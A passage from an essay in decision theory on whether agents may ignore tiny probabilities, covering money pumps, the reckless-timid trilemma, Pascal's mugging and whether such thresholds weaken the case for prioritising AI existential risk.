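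Truncation produces the same jump at any threshold the agent uses. Smith's principle is milder only because the agent may choose a threshold low enough to count both prospects. That seems sensible in the example with 10^80 lives, but the size of the payoff has then influenced what she treats as negligible. A mugger could therefore make her count his offer by raising the reward.

### Money pumps

Ignoring small probabilities also conflicts with independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. If you prefer X to Y, independence requires you to prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided you would otherwise get the same thing in both cases. But X's outcomes are less probable when you have only a chance of X, so they can fall below the threshold at which you ignore them.

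Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1/1000 and can choose either X, a 1/500 chance of 10,000 units, or Y, 10 units for sure. She values X at 20 units, so she prefers it to Y. Now suppose she will get the option she chooses only if a spinner with four equal sections stops on red. Her chance of winning 10,000 units with X falls to 1/2000, which she ignores, so she values X at zero. She values Y at 2.5 units, so she now prefers Y.

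A trader can exploit this. He gives her the ticket for X and offers to swap it for the ticket for Y if she pays him 1 unit, and she accepts. If the spinner stops on red, she now has 10 units for sure, and he offers to swap them for X if she pays another unit. She accepts, because X is again worth 20 units to her. She has paid 2 units to end up with the X she started with. If the spinner does not stop on red, she has paid 1 unit for nothing. Either way, she is worse off than if she had never traded.

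This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together guarantee a loss. Kosonen examines several policies that might protect an agent who ignores small probabilities, such as making a plan and sticking to it, but still considers the pump based on independence a difficult challenge.

Smith's agent can avoid this trader by setting her threshold below 1/2000 before the first exchange. She then values the ticket for X at 5 and keeps it. But to be safe in general, she would need to know which trades are coming, because a longer series of spins can push the probability of the same prize below any threshold she has set.

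Agents who maximize expected utility, with no upper limit on utility, are exploitable too. Beckstead and Thomas consider two independent St. Petersburg games. Such an agent would trade any winnings from the first game for a chance to play the second, because the winnings are finite and the second game has infinite expected utility. A trader can therefore charge her a fee after each game to replace her winnings with a new game, so that she keeps paying and never keeps a prize.

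Arntzenius and his co-authors defend against this charge by arguing that Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, show nothing about rationality in infinite cases. They take this as evidence that a reasonable utility function may be unbounded. If they are right, exchanging one St. Petersburg game for another does not show that the agent is irrational. But their defence does not apply to the trader with the spinner, who needs only two exchanges and a handful of outcomes. Exploitability is therefore a more serious problem for people who ignore small probabilities than for people who maximize expected utility, who cannot be exploited in this way when there are finitely many outcomes.

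### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Expected utility theory is still open to objection, because Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory, when faced with trades like the devil's, must prefer the last ticket to the first (recklessness), refuse some trade along the way (timidity), or deny that a chain of improvements ends in something better (non-transitivity). The result holds for lives saved as well as years of life, however strictly one defines a "slight" fall in probability.

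The proof, which does not rely on expected utility, starts from a sure payoff. If a theory is not timid, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. Finitely many such falls can lower the probability from one to any positive number. Each prospect in the series is better than the one before, so if betterness is transitive, the last is better than the first. The theory is therefore reckless, because it prefers a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to the original sure payoff.

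An agent with a fixed threshold is timid. With a threshold of 1/1000, she accepts 6,904 of the devil's trades and refuses the next, which would lower her probability of surviving the night to just below 1/1000. By then her probability of surviving is already only about 1/1000, so the threshold has hardly protected her.

Timidity can also make the value of an act depend on distant events that the act can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that, whatever we do, there is a probability just below the threshold that some number of people exist in another galaxy. One option creates an enormous number of people here if the distant people exist. The other creates far fewer people here, in a much less probable case in which the distant people don't exist. An agent who ignores tails will ignore the first option's benefit, because it comes in a case below the threshold. With the second option, the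 total probability that there will be any people exceeds the threshold, so she prefers it, even if the first would create a trillion times more people with a trillion times greater probability.

Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory allows a gamble like the St. Petersburg game. For any payoff, there is a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for sure, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for sure, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than every one of its possible outcomes. To deny this, one would have to deny that a gamble that never pays less than another is at least as good. A reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for sure.

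Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the general difficulties for moderates, who reject fanaticism, are also difficulties for fanatics, so they give little reason to abandon moderation. That seems right about the trilemma, where every position has a drawback. The argument is less convincing as a defence of any particular threshold, because the missile case and the jump at the cutoff are problems only for people who use a threshold.

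Smith's variable threshold lets an agent avoid timidity in the devil's trades, but doing so risks the third result. Suppose she sets the threshold for each trade low enough to count both tickets, and so accepts all 50,000 trades. If the devil now offers her original ticket back, she may treat this as a new decision and use a threshold of 1/1000. Her current ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so she will then value it at nothing and pay to return to the single year of life she began with.

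## Does ignoring tiny chances weaken the case for prioritizing AI risk?

In a 2015 Vox article, the journalist Dylan Matthews compared AI risk to a mugging. He had just spent a weekend at a conference of people who study how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them thought preventing an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential, should come before relieving poverty. They told him that 10^52 people might live in the future, so even a minute reduction in the risk from AI would save more lives than poverty relief ever could. Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints.

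Matthews also doubted that anyone understood AI risk well enough to tell how much a donation would reduce it. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander's reply to him, quotes his example of a donation to an AI risk charity. If the donation lowers the probability of doom by 10^-17, it saves 10^35 lives in expectation, but if it lowers the probability by 10^-65, it saves only a ten-trillionth of a life.

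Matthews wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong to take the technology so lightly, but the comparison survives. The writer Cory Doctorow, who does not expect current techniques to lead to intelligence, called an essay of April 2026 "A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers", according to Feedbagel's *Cory Doctorow's Critique of AI Doomerism*. In a form that Smith's principle could support, the argument runs:

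1. The case for putting AI risk ahead of causes such as global poverty multiplies a tiny probability of preventing a catastrophe by an astronomical number of lives.
2. The same multiplication would justify handing your wallet to Pascal's mugger.
3. A rational person may keep the wallet, because she may ignore a probability that small.
4. So a rational person may also decline to put AI risk first.

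Smith aimed his principle at the Pasadena game, and other philosophers have connected it with AI. Kosonen devotes the last chapter of her thesis to whether ignoring small probabilities undermines concern for the far future, and Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities asks when a donor may round such probabilities down to zero.

### Which probability is tiny?

The case for prioritizing AI risk involves the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, the probability that a particular person or grant prevents it, and the probability that the future is vast. People on both sides often answer a claim about one of these with a figure for another.

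Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe are mostly not tiny. Kosonen cites a 2018 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the far future, treat 1 in 1,000 as a very conservative figure for the same period. More recently, the blogger Ozy Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. Brennan reports in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that they gave answers like 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. They are not a neutral sample, because people who expect AI to cause extinction are more likely to work on preventing it. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, and someone who shares Doctorow's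 doubts would presumably go lower.

Brennan argues that 1% is an ordinary probability, about the share of Americans who are in prison or jail at any time. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, and suggests that probabilities might become Pascalian at around 10^-10. Brennan's 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three historical thresholds described earlier. Anyone who objects that an AI catastrophe is too improbable to think about needs an estimate far below any of these figures.

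But Thornley (2026) explains in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that a high risk of catastrophe does not answer the objection. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all of humanity to heaven or all of it to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to accept, because the probability that handing over your wallet makes any difference is minuscule. Thornley thinks the relevant probability is the chance that you avert the catastrophe. He thinks this chance is high enough for AI, since his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He gives no figure, though, and many people that close to a president have no noticeable influence on the president's decisions.

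A commenter on Brennan's post raises another difficulty, arguing that the Pascalian probability is the chance that septillions of people will ever live, and that this chance falls as the risk of extinction rises. On this view, citing a 50% chance of doom to defend AI safety makes the astronomical numbers less credible. This objection seems right against anyone who claims that the slightest reduction in risk outweighs every other concern, but it is much weaker against people who think the risk is worth reducing for the sake of those already alive.

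### One career or 100,000

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is 10% and that one career in AI safety would remove a millionth of it. The career then lowers the probability of catastrophe by

0.1 × 0.000001 = 10^-7

or 1 in 10 million. If the catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people now alive, the career saves 800 lives in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. The case for it therefore does not need a vast future. It does need the agent to count a chance of 1 in 10 million.

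The table compares this with some of Kosonen's figures for donations. Her figures for AI use the conservative risk of 1 in 1,000 and assume that $1 billion of spending would remove 1% of it.

| Action | Reduction in risk | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One career in AI safety | 1 in 10 million | ignores | ignores | counts |
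| 100,000 such careers | 1 in 100 | counts | counts | counts |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | ignores | ignores | counts |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | ignores | counts | counts |
| $10,000 for asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | ignores | ignores | ignores |

If the effects of 100,000 careers add up, together they lower the risk by a percentage point, which nobody proposes to ignore. The billion-dollar row is a harder case because the reduction is only 1 in 100,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends ignoring small probabilities, treats that figure as implausibly high for a threshold and concludes that AI safety passes the test. But Buffon's threshold is 1 in 10,000, which would rule the reduction out. If the risk were 10% instead of 0.1%, the same billion dollars would achieve a reduction of 1 in 1,000, which is above Buffon's threshold.

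The table applies each threshold to the chance of making a difference. Smith's own method, Truncation, applies it to outcomes, which changes the answer. The career lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99999%. With or without it, the probabilities of catastrophe and survival are both far above any threshold, so the agent ignores neither outcome, and her expected utility calculation counts the full 10^-7 reduction. To ignore the career's effect, she would have to treat "my career prevents the catastrophe" as a separate outcome.

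This makes Truncation less useful to the objector than it first appears. An agent who follows it would also count the offer from Thornley's stranger, because paying him slightly raises the probability of heaven, which is already about 50%. Truncation protects her from a mugger who promises something that would otherwise almost certainly not happen, but not from one who offers to slightly raise the odds of something that may well happen anyway.

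RNP permits people to ignore tiny chances but does not require them to, so it cannot show that someone who chooses a career in AI risk is irrational. It also sets no threshold, so it cannot show that 1 in 10 million is small enough to ignore. At most, RNP could help to rebut the claim that every rational altruist must put AI risk first. That rebuttal would need a separate argument for a threshold above 1 in 10 million, and a reason to apply it to the difference one person makes.

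### Kosonen on the far future

Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism, which she defines as the view that, in the most important decisions, the expected value of what we do depends mainly on its effects in the far future. She answers the suggestion that existential risks are too improbable to matter first by citing estimates like Ord's. She adds that tail discounting, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a prospect, would count near-term extinction even if it were very improbable. Extinction is clearly not the best possible outcome, and it is not the worst, because there is a real chance that the future holds more suffering than happiness. It therefore falls in the middle of the range, which tail discounting keeps.

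Another argument against longtermism is that if we ignore unlikely futures with space settlement or digital minds, too few future people remain to support it. Kosonen tests this with a donor who has $10,000. Spent on malaria bednets, the money would save about 2.5 lives. Spent on AI safety, it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, which would save more lives in expectation if more than 25 billion people can be expected to live in the far future. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, that takes 182 years. Allowing for a constant yearly risk of extinction, and counting nobody who lives in the next century, Kosonen finds that humanity's expected lifespan needs to be at least 265 years, which means a yearly risk of no more than 0.38%. Ord's estimate for all existential risks together, 1 in 6 over a century, is below that limit, at about 0.18% a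 year.

Some of Brennan's interviewees would disagree with that figure for yearly risk. If there is a 50% chance of extinction every decade, humanity can expect to last only about 15 years, and there is almost no far future to protect. Longtermists can answer that the danger will pass once we have learned to handle AI, though the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that risk will fall that way. The case for working on AI holds either way. A 50% risk is 500 times the one in Kosonen's calculation, so if $1 billion still removes 1% of it, $10,000 saves, in expectation, about 400 people alive today.

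The more serious challenge is that the donor will almost certainly make no difference. Kosonen formulates this challenge using a theory that ignores improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. In one state, AI causes a catastrophe whatever the donor does; in another, her donation prevents it; in a third, there is no catastrophe whether or not she donates. If her threshold for ignoring states is above 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the state in which her donation matters and gives to bednets.

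A donor who reasons like this can have circular preferences. In one of Kosonen's examples, the risk from AI is 5% and the threshold is 2%, set unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple. Bednets save two lives. A pure AI safety programme lowers the risk to 3%, and a mixed programme lowers it to 4% and saves one life. The donor prefers the pure programme to bednets, because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. She prefers bednets to the mixed programme, because she ignores the one-point difference in risk and bednets save one more life. But she also prefers the mixed programme to the pure one, for the same reason. Comparing every option with doing nothing avoids the circle, but Kosonen shows that if the donor also groups states by what is at stake in them, she can prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse than another.

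Her main reply uses an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Many people have defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it, and if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Firing has a small downside. If everyone ignores the tiny chance that her own shot will matter, nobody will fire and the asteroid will hit. These people are unselfish and all want the same thing, but they fail to get it because they all follow the same theory.

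To avoid this, each person has to ask whether the group has a significant chance of making a difference. But then the AI donor must ask the same question, and Kosonen thinks that all the donors together have such a chance. She argues that if judging by the group's effect is implausible, then so is ignoring small probabilities, because it lets the asteroid hit, so the case for longtermism holds either way.

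Kosonen reports that Smith and Monton already hold that one person's similar choices over time must be judged together, so a donor could not make a large gift negligible by splitting it into a thousand small ones. This leaves open whether she must also count other people's gifts, and a commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that she need not. Someone who skips her seatbelt today may keep skipping it, so she has reason to treat all her journeys as one decision, but a typical person has hardly any influence over humanity's strategy on AI. In the example above, if one person dropped out, the other 99,999 careers would still lower the risk by almost exactly one percentage point.

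Kosonen acknowledges problems with judging by the group's effect. It requires deciding who belongs to the group, including whether future generations or distant aliens do. If the group is small, its members can fail together with the people outside it, just as the individuals did with the asteroid. If it is very large, they may hardly ever ignore a tiny chance, and the theory becomes expected utility theory in practice. What a person should do also depends on how many strangers face a similar choice, which she usually cannot know. One way to justify the approach is to treat your own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, but this works only if they really are similar.

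These difficulties are real, but only for the theory that ignores small probabilities. Someone who counts small probabilities can support the 100,000th career for its own contribution of 10^-7, without deciding who is in the group. Kosonen's argument therefore seems strong against using a threshold to dismiss AI safety as a whole. It is less effective against applying a threshold to the next donation. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* calculates that if the future holds 10^24 people, spending $4,000 to lower existential risk by 1 in 10^24 does as much expected good as saving a life with bednets. Every threshold in the table would reject that donation unless it were part of something larger, and this is close to what Matthews was complaining about.

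### Muggings, long shots and coarse evidence

You can refuse Pascal's mugger without refusing every long shot. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers, each made in exchange for your pocket change. One man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. A warlord offers to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if they had the same expected value, because snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits our understanding of the world, whereas the magic would force us to abandon that understanding.

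He proposes a principle modelled on RNP that lets an agent ignore outlandish outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is outlandish if it could occur only under theories of the world that the agent scarcely believes, even taken together. To illustrate the last condition, he imagines a device in the agent's garage that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. An agent torn between the theories must not switch it on, however bizarre its effect would seem to a believer in the rival theory.

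AI risk is more like the device than the magic. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to theories on which advanced AI kills everyone cannot call the outcome outlandish, and a researcher could help prevent it without breaking any law of nature. Under Kaczmarek's principle, she could still ignore fantastic stories about how her work might help. The comparison with snow is imperfect, though, because we have no record for superhuman AI comparable to the weather records for Los Angeles.

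Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a way to refuse the mugger without any threshold. A tiny chance of a vast reward may stand out only because somebody has mentioned it. If keeping your wallet gives you equally good chances of rewards that nobody has mentioned, the chances cancel out. This would undermine AI safety work only if the work were as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. A commenter on Thornley's post says that most people in the field think some respected projects are making things worse, and Thornley agrees that the calculation should include the chance of causing doom. If the career in the example has a 10^-7 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 × 10^-7 chance of causing one, its expected benefit falls from 800 lives to 80. That is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but the argument relies on counting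 small probabilities rather than ignoring them.

Clatterbuck's defence of rounding down, written for Rethink Priorities, comes closest to Matthews's complaint about precision. Evidence may be too coarse to distinguish one probability from another, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. Clatterbuck argues that we may then treat the two probabilities as equal when we decide. The threshold therefore depends on how fine the evidence is rather than on taste.

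The argument applies to large probabilities as well as tiny ones. Clatterbuck would allow someone to round 0.50001 to 0.5, and no evidence we have could distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from one of 9.99999%. Coarse evidence therefore threatens the case for a single career more directly than RNP does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the 10% as well, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. But an estimate can be unreliable without being low, and if the plausible range runs from 1% to 50%, nothing in it is close enough to zero to round down.

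Clatterbuck also thinks that how we round a probability should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose you know only that a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Wrongly rounding up wastes the price of a launcher, while wrongly rounding down gives up a chance to save the world. You therefore have good reason to act on a higher figure. Rounding down becomes more reasonable when there are dangers on both sides, for instance if terrorists might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards the Earth. On existential risk, she advises caution when a project's high expected value comes from remote possibilities about which we are mostly ignorant. She also warns against counting the chance that a technology averts an AI disaster while forgetting the chance that it hastens one. This is sensible advice for choosing between projects, but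 it gives no general reason to neglect AI risk, and anyone who rounded all 100,000 careers down to zero would miss their combined effect of a whole percentage point.

### A cutoff for AI agents

Smith's principle also inspired Vipul Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail* (January 2026), which proposes that an AI agent should ignore any outcome less probable than a breakdown of its own reasoning, so that nobody could manipulate it with fantastic promises. For a well-designed system he imagines a threshold of 10^-10 or less, so the career in the example would still count. The paper is very short, has a single author and reports no experiments. An obvious problem is that less reliable agents would have higher thresholds, so a system that breaks down once in a thousand decisions would ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a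 breakdown and that specialists can analyse the rest separately, but this assumes that the agent is already extremely reliable.
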